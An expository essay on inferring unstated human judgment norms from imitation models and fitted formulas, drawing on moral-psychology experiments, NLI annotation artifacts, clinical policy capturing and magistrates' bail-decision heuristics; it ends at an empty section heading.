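# Recovering tacit human norms from models trained to imitate human judgment

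## Tacit norms, imitation models and what counts as recovering a rule

A tacit norm is a standard that people apply in judging and would accept as theirs, but cannot fully state unprompted. Editors, doctors and magistrates work by such standards, as does anyone who finds one answer better than another without being able to explain why. Psychologists have long tried to infer these standards by fitting simple formulas to a person's past decisions, a method they call policy capturing. With machine learning, researchers can instead train an imitation model, which predicts the judgments people gave whether or not those judgments were correct, and then derive explicit rules from it. High accuracy does not show whether such a rule is the criterion people use or only a pattern that predicts their choices.

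### Three principles of harm

Moral psychology offers a clear example of people following a principle they cannot state. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) tested three principles. Under the action principle, harm caused by acting is worse than equal harm caused by failing to act. Under the intention principle, harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Under the contact principle, harm caused by touching the victim is worse than harm caused without touch.

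The 332 participants, visitors to a website, rated 32 short scenarios on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Two scenarios served as attention checks. The other 30 formed 18 pairs, six for each principle, and the scenarios in each pair differed in only one respect. In one scenario, Frank pushes a man off a footbridge into the path of a boxcar, and the man's body slows it enough to save five people further along. Evan does the same without touching the man, by pulling a lever that drops him. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it there. Unlike Evan, he does not intend to use the man. In all 18 pairs the average ratings differed in the predicted direction, and in 17 the difference was statistically significant. The differences were mostly modest, ranging from 0.1 to 1.7 points.

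Participants then saw pairs of cases that they had judged in line with one of the principles. The researchers reminded them which case they had found more permissible and asked them to justify the difference. A justification counted as sufficient if it named any factual difference that could account for the ratings, but 95 percent of the sufficient justifications relied on the principle under test.

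| Share of justifications | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Unsure how to justify the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Blamed a slip, or assumed facts not in the scenario | 10% | 29% | 32% |

These are shares of 526 justifications, not of people, and one justification could fall under several headings, but the contrast between the two principles is still large. People followed the intention principle but mostly could not name it. They could usually name the difference behind the contact principle, but some then disowned it; one participant wrote that the view "is hard to justify now." Cushman and colleagues say participants often rejected the contact principle. That is a little strong given that outright denials made up 13 percent, though the many alternative explanations point the same way. For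 those who disowned it, contact was an unendorsed influence, meaning something that affects people's judgments but that they would reject as a reason.

The intention principle is a good candidate for a tacit norm, but nobody stated it to the participants and asked whether they accepted it. Philosophers have long defended it as the doctrine of double effect, so some people would certainly accept it. But Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between act and omission, and between means and side effect, also shape how people represent events in nonmoral terms, and that these representations help to explain the moral judgments. The apparent moral standard may therefore be partly a by-product of how people make sense of events in general.

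### Knowing, telling and guessing

The philosopher Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." Polanyi's earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), starts with skills. A cyclist can keep balance without being able to say how, or even while holding a wrong theory of how. People recognize a familiar face at a glance, though any description they could give would fit millions of others. Polanyi thought such knowledge could be analyzed. In experiments that the paper describes, people came to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables but named the wrong syllables when asked. Polanyi notes that the right ones are easy to observe once someone has identified them. But he also pointed out that although motion studies can isolate some of the movements in a skill, a learner still has to find the knack of combining them. By the same reasoning, a list of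 correct criteria could fail to capture all of the judgment it came from.

People asked for their reasons seldom say they have no idea. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that their answers come from general theories about what plausibly causes what, not from direct access to their own thinking. In one of their studies, 52 passersby in a shop chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet no one gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people may have denied it to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies do not prove that accurate reports are impossible.

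Later work suggests that people can sometimes report what influenced their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then say how much weight they had given each attribute. Across three studies, the average correlation between the stated weights and those inferred from the choices was 0.80, 0.86 and 0.57. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately than the person did, which suggests that the choosers had some inside knowledge. But the attributes were on the screen, and participants knew from the start that they should attend to how they chose. The results are therefore weak evidence that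 people can report an influence no one has thought to list, such as an item's position in a row of stockings.

### From a person to a written rule

A magazine's editors may accept or reject thousands of articles without ever writing down their criteria. To recover the criteria, a researcher can collect the decisions, train a model to imitate them and distill the model into a page of rules, but each step can go wrong.

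The decisions are an imperfect record of what the editors thought. The editors may have rejected a good article because the magazine had just run one on the same subject. If a dozen editors with different tastes share the work, their pooled decisions may fit an average standard that none of them holds. The model has only the information the researcher gives it. If the editors knew the writers' names and the model has only the text, it will pick up whatever in the text correlates with the names. Writing the rules simplifies the model, and the person who puts a pattern into words may make it sound better than it is. They might write "clear argument" when the pattern is really a preference for short sentences.

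The difficulty remains even if we check the result against the editors' own account. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, observes that such a check compares two reconstructions of the judge's policy, one inferred statistically from judgments and one the judge describes when asked. If they differ, the judge may lack self-insight, or either reconstruction may be poor.

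A researcher can also derive rules directly from the judgments, as policy capturing does, which removes the imitation model as a source of error. But an imitation model can supply unlimited verdicts, including verdicts on articles that no editor ever saw, and it may register patterns that nobody thought to put into a formula. Rules derived from it, however, describe the model. Suppose the model agrees with the editors on 85 of 100 new articles, and the rules agree with the model on 90, which is a fidelity of 90 percent. With only two possible verdicts, the rules disagree with the editors on an article when either the model differs from the editors or the rules differ from the model, but not both. If the two kinds of disagreement never fall on the same article, the rules get 15 + 10 = 25 articles wrong. If all 10 disagreements between the rules and the model fall among the model's 15 errors,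 the rules correct those 10 and only 5 errors remain. In this example, a fidelity of 90 percent is therefore compatible with anything from 75 to 95 percent agreement with the editors.

Even perfect agreement with human judgments would not by itself show which rules people follow. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher Quine (1970) imagines two schools that teach English to Danish boys from different grammars, which permit exactly the same sentences. Both grammars fit the speech of every boy, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, but guide none of them. For Quine, a rule guides people only if they can state it. Noam Chomsky and other linguists believed in an intermediate case, in which speakers heed rules they cannot state. Quine did not rule this out, but he wanted to know what evidence could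 favor one set of unstated rules over another that yields the same verdicts. Anyone who reports having recovered a tacit norm needs to answer the same question.

### Four things a distilled rule may be

Suppose one of the rules for the magazine is to accept articles that state their main claim in the first paragraph, and this rule predicts the editors' decisions well. It could still be any of four things.

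The rule states a tacit norm if the editors do want the claim up front, have never said so, and agree when they read the rule that this is part of what makes an article good.

If an early claim does sway the judges instead, they may regret it, because they regard a slow opening as legitimate and thought they were judging the argument. The researcher has then found an influence that the judges don't endorse.

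Alternatively, the editors may pay no attention to where the claim appears. Perhaps experienced writers tend to put it first and also do better reporting, and the editors favor their work because of the reporting. The claim's position is then a proxy, a feature that predicts judgments only because it correlates with what people respond to.

Finally, the rule may be an artifact of data collection. For example, the archive might hold accepted articles as printed, after copy editors had moved the main claim to the top, but rejected articles as submitted. Artifacts can also come from how the model was trained or how the rules were extracted, and in every case the judges had no part in creating the pattern.

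Predictive accuracy may not distinguish these cases. What counts as a rule can also vary between people, since one editor may endorse what another rejects. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a proxy or an artifact because that feature predicts the training labels.

### Labels guessed from half the question

Shortcuts became notorious in language research around 2018 through a task called natural language inference. A model reads one sentence (the premise) and must decide whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) is true, might be true or is false. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, paid online workers read image captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The question can't be answered without the premise,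 yet the classifier chose the right label 67 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied text, the classifier scored about 53 percent, compared with 35 percent for the most common label.

When asked for a false sentence, the workers often wrote a negation or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. When asked for a true one, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal." The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors." Models that read both sentences also benefited from these habits. The best of three strong models of the time scored 86.5 percent on the full SNLI test, but 72.7 percent on the items that the one-sentence classifier got wrong.

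Gururangan and colleagues stress that the artifacts make no particular example incorrect, but the sample is skewed. A rule distilled from such data can therefore look sound. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) examined part of SNLI and found that 93 percent of the hypotheses containing the word "Nobody" were contradictions. Labeling every such hypothesis a contradiction would be accurate on that data, but the rule doesn't describe what anyone means by a contradiction.

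The problem was worse when language models replaced the workers. Proebsting and Poliak gave three models the instructions that the SNLI workers had received, and a stronger one-sentence classifier reached 86 to 96 percent accuracy on what the models wrote, against 72 percent on SNLI itself. Dataset builders now run the one-sentence check themselves, and some datasets pass it. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, models that see only the hypothesis score below chance.

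### Five tests of recovery

The usual test of a rule is whether it predicts new cases. The researcher sets some articles aside, derives the rules from the rest and counts how often the rules match the editors' decisions on the articles set aside. Success shows that a rule is more than an accident of the cases it came from, but little else, since all four kinds of rule can pass. The 67 percent for SNLI was also a score on new cases, and those came from the same skewed source.

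A researcher can also change the feature and observe how people's judgments change. Each editor would receive one of two versions of the same article, with the main claim either at the top or further down. If the acceptance rate differs between versions, the feature has an effect, and the rule is not merely a proxy or an artifact. Cushman and colleagues used paired dilemmas in this way. The test requires human judgments, because changing the text and observing the imitation model shows only what the model relies on. Changing one feature alone is also hard, since moving a claim may make the whole article clearer. The test also cannot distinguish a tacit norm from an influence that people do not endorse, such as the position of the stockings, which would easily pass.

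Establishing that a recovered rule is one of the judges' own reasons requires showing it to them and asking whether they accept it as such. But people also accept plausible reasons that played no part in their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's filthy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, yet 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included their colleagues'. They were no better at recognizing the policies they had stated than those the researchers had inferred from their decisions. Recognition is most informative when researchers have already changed the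 feature the rule names and found that the judgments change with it.

A rule is stable across methods if it comes back when the researcher uses another algorithm, another model or another sample of decisions. If it appears under only one method, that method probably produced it. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) pooled the criteria proposed by four discovery methods, but still checked separately whether each criterion was spurious. This check was needed because different methods can agree on the same artifact if they work from the same flawed record. For example, Gururangan and colleagues tried two other kinds of classifier on the hypotheses and got similar results. Disagreement between methods is not conclusive either, because different lists of rules, like Quine's two grammars, can fit the same judgments equally well.

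Proxies are especially likely to fail in new settings. If the claim-first rule works only because experienced writers put their claims first, it should fail at a magazine that publishes beginners, or one where every contributor is a veteran. Failure would not prove that the rule was a proxy, since editors elsewhere may hold other norms. Success does not rule out a proxy either. The one-sentence classifier that Proebsting and Poliak trained on sentences by human workers scored 88 percent on sentences written by GPT-4, compared with only 72 percent on new human ones. The artifact persisted despite a complete change of writers, quite possibly because the instructions had stayed the same.

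## Clinicians' diagnoses and the linear models that predict them

In the 1950s the psychologist Kenneth Hammond began fitting formulas to the judgments of clinicians, whose reasoning he regarded as partly intuitive and hard to communicate. This work led to policy capturing, as Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. In one early study, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond fitted a formula to each clinician's estimates for half of the patients. The formulas predicted the estimates for the other half with a median correlation of 0.85. Each formula was a small imitation model whose criteria could be read directly from the weight it gave each piece of information.

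### Fitting a formula to a judge

Hoffman (1960) set out the method in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*. The researcher describes every case by the same cues, each expressed as a number or an ordered category, and gives the judge no other information. In one of Hoffman's examples, judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from profiles of nine cues. The researcher then looks for the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to the ratings:

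J = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ

Here J is the predicted judgment, the Xs are the values of the k cues, and the bs are their weights. Multiple regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Careful researchers also hold back some cases to test the formula on, and repeat others to see how consistently the judge responds.

Raw regression weights can mislead. Suppose that cue A correlates 0.40 with the judgments and cue B does not correlate with them at all, but A and B correlate 0.707 with each other. With everything on a common scale, regression gives A a weight of 0.80 and B a weight of −0.57, because subtracting B removes a part of A that has nothing to do with the judgments. B would get this weight even if the judge had never seen it. Hoffman therefore converted each regression weight into a relative weight:

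w = β × r ÷ R²

In this formula, β is the cue's regression weight on the common scale, r is the correlation between the cue and the judgments, and R is the correlation between the linear model's predictions and the judgments. The relative weights add up to 1. In the example, A gets 1 and B gets 0.

The conversion does not correct for a cue that the researcher left out. If the judge responds to that cue, its weight will be assigned to a correlated cue in the formula, which is a good reason to control everything the judge sees, as Hoffman insisted. Relative weights also depend on the sample of cases. A cue that barely varies across the sample can't account for much of the variation in the judgments, even if it would matter a great deal to the judge when it did vary.

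### What "paramorphic" means

Two of Hoffman's judges of intelligence rated the same profiles again several days later. For one judge, the formula's predictions correlated 0.95 with the ratings, higher than the judge's own reliability of 0.88. For the other, the correlation was 0.83, and the formula still did not explain about 18 percent of the variation after Hoffman allowed for the judge's inconsistency.

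Predicting the first judge's verdicts with a weighted sum does not show that the judge was adding up weighted cues. Hoffman borrowed the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy to mark this gap between predicting judgments and describing the process behind them. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. Likewise, a weighted sum and a judge may produce the same verdicts in different ways. Hoffman also gave a mathematical example. For positive scores X and Y, the formulas X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY) always give the same answer, so even perfect prediction could not show which calculation a judge performs.

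This did not trouble Hoffman, because he thought a scientific model needed only to predict, not to resemble anything inside the judge. But it is a limitation for anyone trying to recover a norm, and Quine raised much the same one with his two grammars. Hammond was less cautious in 1964, when he and his colleagues called clinicians' inferences "nearly identical with the multiple-regression procedure both in function and in content." He later regretted overemphasizing regression, and researchers have since fitted judgments successfully with much simpler rules that may use a single cue.

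### Clinicians against models of themselves

A formula fitted to a clinician's judgments can be more accurate than the clinician. Goldberg demonstrated this in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that yields a profile of scores. He used the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic, using only the 11 scores in the patient's profile. Goldberg then regressed each psychologist's ratings on the scores, without using the diagnoses, and rated the patients again with the resulting formula.

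The average psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average model's correlated 0.31. The margin was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the profiles and compared them with the psychologists on the remaining nine-tenths, the model was still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons. At one of the seven sites, however, the psychologists were clearly better, with a correlation of 0.20 against the models' 0.13.

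The lens model equation accounts for the margin. It comes from Hammond's adaptation of a theory of perception, in which people can know a hidden state of the world only through imperfect cues. In the version that Goldberg used, a judge's accuracy is

rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

The equation uses two weighted sums of the same cues, one fitted to the outcome (here, the diagnoses) and the other to the judgments. The table defines each symbol and gives Goldberg's values for the average psychologist and for the averaged ratings of all 29.

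| Symbol | Meaning | Average psychologist | Averaged ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Accuracy: correlation between judgments and outcome | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Rₑ | Task predictability: correlation between the outcome and the weighted sum fitted to it | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rₛ | Judge consistency: correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum fitted to them | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| G | Matching: correlation between the two weighted sums | 0.68 | 0.72 |
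| C | Correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| rₘ | Accuracy of the model of the judge | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The model of a judge consists only of the weighted sum, so it always produces the same output for the same case. Its Rₛ is therefore 1 and the second term is zero, leaving rₘ = G Rₑ.

If C is zero, nothing the judge does outside the weighted sum helps to predict the outcome. A judge with G = 0.7, Rₑ = 0.6 and Rₛ = 0.8 then has an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336. The model's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the whole difference comes from replacing 0.8 with 1. To match the model, the judge would need some skill that the weighted sum misses, and the second term would have to add 0.084. The two square roots in that term are 0.8 and 0.6, so C would have to be 0.084 ÷ 0.48 = 0.175.

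Goldberg's psychologists had a little of this skill. With the average values in the equation, removing their inconsistency raises accuracy by about 0.072, and discarding their skill beyond the weighted sum lowers it by about 0.045. The net gain of about 0.027 is close to the 0.03 that Goldberg observed. The averaged ratings support the same explanation. Averaging across 29 people cancels much of their random error, and the model then had no advantage, with an accuracy of 0.33 against 0.35 for the averaged ratings.

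These results do not show how judges reach their diagnoses. The calculation would be the same for a judge who added up scores, ran through a checklist or compared each patient with a remembered one, provided the correlations were the same. Rₛ falls below 1 when a judge is inconsistent, but also when a judge uses the cues in a consistent way that a weighted sum cannot express. Modeling also does not remove errors that a judge makes consistently. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some information, a model of them will reproduce it. A model can therefore be more accurate than the judges and still contain an influence that they would reject.

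Goldberg could treat clinicians' departures from the formula as mostly error because their judgments could be checked against patients' actual diagnoses. When an editor departs from a formula, there may be no comparable answer to check against, so the departure could be a lapse or could reflect a criterion that the formula lacks.

### Random weights and equal weights

Goldberg thought the findings supported the view that people form sound strategies but apply them inconsistently. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, objected that this conclusion requires comparing the judge's weights with weights from another source. Any formula with fixed weights is perfectly consistent, so the judge's weights deserve credit only if they are more accurate than the alternatives.

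Dawes and Corrigan made that comparison for five tasks. For each task they built 10,000 formulas with weights of random size, fixing only the signs so that each cue counted in the right direction. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The first task was Goldberg's. In the second and third, two groups of graduate students predicted other students' first-year grades. In the fourth, an admissions committee's ratings served as predictions of how faculty would later rate the students it admitted. In the fifth, laboratory volunteers estimated values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

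| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

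Random weights did about as well as the judges' own in two tasks, better in two and worse in one. Equal weights did better in all five. Dawes concluded that expertise lies mainly in knowing what to look for and whether it raises or lowers the prediction, and much less in combining the information. He cited a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded various features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did.

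So many weights work because weighted sums of the same cues tend to correlate highly with one another, as long as corresponding weights have the same sign and the cues aren't negatively correlated. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", meaning that moving away from the best weights reduces accuracy very little.

The table concerns outcomes, but the same arithmetic applies when the target is the judge's own ratings. Suppose a judge gives cue Y twice the weight of cue X, with enough random error that the correct formula correlates 0.80 with the ratings. A formula that weights X and Y equally would correlate 0.76 with the ratings if the cues are unrelated, and 0.79 if the cues correlate 0.5 with each other. A few dozen cases are too few to tell the formulas apart by their fit, even though they imply different things about what the judge cares about. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the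 weights reflect the judge's criteria, though it is better evidence of whether a cue raises or lowers the ratings.

More cases help, and so does choosing them well. Dawes says that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. *On heuristic and linear models of judgment* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) compared five rules for choosing between two options, some weighted sums and some much simpler. Sensible rules agreed more often than one might expect, but disagreed on 8 to 30 percent of the cases. Those are the cases to show a judge, because a judge's answers can favor one rule over another only where the rules disagree.

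### Whether judges know their own weights

Judges might be able to report which weights they use if a formula's fit cannot determine them. Hoffman asked judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to their importance. The points closely matched the relative weights for the judge of intelligence whom the formula fitted less well, but not for the judge whom it fitted almost perfectly, where the mismatch was largest on three of the nine cues. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but evidently a formula can predict someone's judgments very well without matching that person's own account of them. According to Dhami and Mumpower, the clinicians in the inkblot study could not state their weights accurately either.

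The method soon spread to finance, where people had argued that investment analysts should turn their vague reasons into explicit quantities that others could test. *Analyzing the use of information in investment decision making* (Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, 1972) describes one such experiment, but tells readers to treat it as an illustration of the method because the sample of participants and cases was limited. It is therefore weak evidence about how well investors know themselves.

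Morris and colleagues also object that such studies in the 1970s and 1980s scored people as if everyone combined all the attributes in a weighted sum. In their experiments with homes and films, that model best described only 40 percent of participants, and the others simplified in some way. Someone who truthfully reports ignoring most of the attributes may look mistaken when the report is compared with weights from the wrong kind of model. The participants whose stated weights proved so accurate also knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35 to 47 percent correctly identified which simplifying rules they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. People may therefore know what mattered to them and still be wrong about how they used it to decide, which makes it harder to learn the process by asking them.

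Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, examined a less demanding kind of self-knowledge. In this line of research, participants try to pick out their own policy from several, each shown as a set of cue weights. Dhami and Mumpower report that participants were quite successful, and that the method indicates more insight than asking people to state their weights.

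People who can recognize their weights but can't state them know something about how they judge that they leave out when describing it freely. Common beliefs about which cues ought to matter cannot fully explain this recognition, because those beliefs would fit other people's policies equally well. But the knowledge may be slight. Someone who remembers caring mostly about one cue could pick out the right policy without knowing the other weights, especially if the alternatives are very different. The study of British family doctors also suggested that a person's own statement is not a reliable standard for judging a fitted policy.

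Whether clinicians recognize a model's weights as their own is still more relevant to tacit norms than whether they can describe those weights unprompted, but they can recognize a weight without accepting it as a reason. For example, a psychologist might see at once that they rely on one scale as heavily as the formula does, and wish they didn't.

### Patterns that a sum should miss

Many clinicians would reject linear models of their judgment because they believe they read patterns. They hold that judgment is configural, meaning that the significance of one cue depends on the others, and that no weighted sum can express this. The data Goldberg used were a reasonable place to look for such judgment. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who collected them, had chosen the task because MMPI users believed that psychotic and neurotic profiles differed in their overall pattern.

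Hoffman tested the claim on a psychologist who had explained in a long interview how he judged sociability from eight scales of a personality questionnaire. He said that some scales counted mainly when they were extreme, and that others worked in pairs. The scores for change and affiliation, for example, mattered only when both were very high or very low. Hoffman built these features into a formula, with products for the paired scales and extra emphasis on extreme scores. Its predictions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while those of a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. The psychologist had also overstated the importance of both pairs, and Hoffman wondered whether people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. But the test covered only one person and one translation of his account into algebra, and a poor translation would have failed even if the account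 was true.

The success of weighted sums can't show that clinicians don't read patterns, because a linear model can closely fit a rule made up entirely of interactions. The ellipses in Dawes's table are an example. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value from its size, eccentricity and grayness by multiplying the three in pairs and adding the products: ij + jk + ik. Each cue therefore counts only in combination with another. A sum of the three cues with equal weights still correlated 0.97 with the true values, because increasing any one cue tends to increase the total.

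The scale of the cues matters too. Dawes describes a study by Libby in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Libby found that 77 percent of the officers were more accurate than the models fitted to their judgments, an apparent exception to Goldberg's result. Goldberg noticed that many of the financial ratios had highly skewed distributions, so he rescaled them and refitted the models to the same judgments. After this change, 72 percent of the models were more accurate than the officers. The officers' earlier advantage was therefore at least partly due to how the ratios were scaled.

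Methods that look for interactions directly sometimes find them. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors, and used analysis of variance, which can separate the effect of each factor from the effects of particular combinations. Both brokers showed substantial configural judgment. *Nonlinear Models of Clinical Judgment* reports that most studies had found little or none, and proposes measuring the nonlinearity that a whole community of judges shares. Pooling judges makes sense because it averages out individual noise and keeps what they have in common. Goldberg's figures are consistent with this, since C rose from 0.08 for the average psychologist to 0.13 for the averaged ratings. Experts probably do respond to some patterns, but these add little to the prediction of most cases.

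A consideration can matter to clinicians even if it adds little to a formula's predictive accuracy. If a clinician makes an exception for 2 patients in 100, a formula without the exception loses at most 2 percentage points of agreement with the clinician's verdicts, and few researchers would notice. Dawes mentions a hospital in Ann Arbor that tried a formula Goldberg had developed for diagnosing psychosis from the MMPI. No clinician had ever matched the formula's overall accuracy, but the hospital stopped using it because it made obvious errors. Dropping it may have been a mistake for diagnosis, but the staff's objections to particular cases were better evidence of their standards than another correlation would have been.

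## Magistrates' bail decisions and the rival rules that fit them

When magistrates in England and Wales adjourn a criminal case, they must decide whether to grant the defendant bail without conditions, grant bail with conditions such as living at a particular address, or order custody. Most magistrates are part-time laypeople who sit in benches of two or three. The Bail Act 1976, as it stood around 2000, gave defendants a right to bail unless an exception applied, for example because they might abscond. Magistrates had to consider the offense, the defendant's record and community ties, and the strength of the evidence, but the Act didn't specify how to weigh these factors.

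The psychologist Mandeep Dhami studied what policy magistrates use to fill that gap. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) compared two models on 342 decisions observed in two London courts. Dhami's doctoral thesis, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (2001), describes how two observers collected the data over four months, recording 159 decisions in Court A, in outer London, and 183 in Court B, in inner London. They coded each hearing on 25 cues and, unlike earlier researchers, could read the papers given to the bench. Dhami counted both conditional bail and custody as punitive decisions, so a defendant who only had to keep living at home was put in the same category as one sent to jail.

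### Adding up or stopping early

One model, called Franklin's rule, is a weighted sum like those that psychologists fitted to clinicians. It predicts a punitive decision if the weights of the cues present in a case add up to at least a threshold. To find a cue's weight, Dhami calculated the share of punitive decisions for each of its values and took the larger share. If magistrates were punitive toward 14 of 18 men and 3 of 9 women, the weight for gender would be 14/18, or 0.78. The threshold was the average total across the cases used to build the model.

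The other model, the matching heuristic, considers cues one at a time instead of adding them up. For each cue, the critical value is the one that received the most punitive decisions (in the example, male). The heuristic ranks the cues by the share of cases with the critical value that ended in a punitive decision. Given a new case, it checks the cues in that order and predicts a punitive decision as soon as it finds a critical value. If it finds none after a fixed number of checks, it predicts unconditional bail. Dhami tried every possible number of checks and kept the one that fitted best.

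Suppose a man charged with burglary appears in Court A. The prosecution accepts unconditional bail and the police had released him without conditions, but the previous court had imposed conditions. The thesis's example heuristic for Court A has three checks: what the prosecution requests, what the previous court decided and what the police decided. The table applies Franklin's rule with six cues instead of 25, made-up weights and a threshold of 2.2.

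| Cue | Weight | Present? | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution requests conditions or custody | 0.9 | No | 0 |
| Previous bench imposed conditions or custody | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Police imposed conditions or custody | 0.8 | No | 0 |
| Serious offense | 0.6 | Yes | 0.6 |
| Previous convictions | 0.6 | No | 0 |
| Weak community ties | 0.6 | No | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.5 |

Franklin's rule predicts unconditional bail because the man's total of 1.5 is below the threshold. The matching heuristic's first check finds nothing, but its second finds the earlier conditions, so it predicts a punitive decision. His clean record and settled home do not affect that prediction. If he had previous convictions and weak community ties, his total would rise to 2.7, and both rules would predict a punitive decision, but for different reasons.

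### A better fit, and how fair the contest was

In the analysis that the thesis reports, Dhami built both models on all but 60 of each court's cases and tested them on those 60, repeating this with ten random splits. The matching heuristic correctly predicted an average of 91.8 percent of Court A's held-out decisions, and Franklin's rule 80.4 percent. In Court B the figures were 85.6 and 73.4 percent. The heuristic typically used only about three cues. Dhami concluded that the courts were "passing the buck," because the decisive cues were earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and previous benches.

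The accuracy makes the exact list of checks look more certain than it is. According to the thesis, the number and order of the cues changed from one split to the next, and the published trees are typical examples. The example for Court B starts with previous convictions for a similar offense, followed by the decisions of the police and the previous court. Information was also often missing. The observers had no police decision for 101 of the 159 cases in Court A and 136 of the 183 in Court B.

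Dhami therefore tried two versions of the heuristic that made opposite predictions when the last cue was missing. The lenient version did better in Court A and the punitive one in Court B, which Dhami took as a sign that Court A presumed innocence. But in each court the two versions differed by only about one percentage point on held-out cases, far too little to support a claim about a court's principles.

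Franklin's rule was also a weak example of a rule that weighs cues. It weighted each cue by comparing the share of punitive decisions for the cue's two values and taking the larger. That number can't be lower than the court's overall share, which is an average of the two. If half of all decisions are punitive, a cue with no bearing on the outcome still gets a weight of 0.5, while a perfect predictor gets only 1. Franklin's rule had to use all 25 cues with these weights, whereas the heuristic could drop any that didn't help.

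Arndt Bröder had already criticized an earlier study by Dhami and Peter Ayton for this kind of comparison. In *Bailing and jailing the unknown way* (2002), he ran their procedure on simulated data and found that it led to invalid conclusions. Part of the problem was that the heuristic had an extra adjustable setting, the number of cues to check. Testing on held-out cases doesn't remove the advantage the heuristic gets from being free to ignore useless cues.

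Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, gave both kinds of model that freedom, trying several ways of ordering and weighting the variables on 639 closed cases from two traffic judges in Israel. The heuristic's advantage disappeared. The weighted sum did very slightly better, but the difference was not significant, and the heuristic used far fewer variables. However, the heuristic's predictions were right only about 60 percent of the time, on a measure where guessing would score 50, so neither model came close to capturing how these judges decided.

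Leiser and Schatzberg also show that the way the heuristic is built can mislead. Suppose a court punishes 300 of 400 men severely, and 90 of 100 women. Women are punished severely at a higher rate (90% against 75%), but the heuristic takes "male" as the critical value because more men than women received severe punishment. A reader of the extracted rule would think the court was harsher on men. That false impression would come from the extraction method, even if the rule predicted most decisions correctly.

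### Ties, and what could break them

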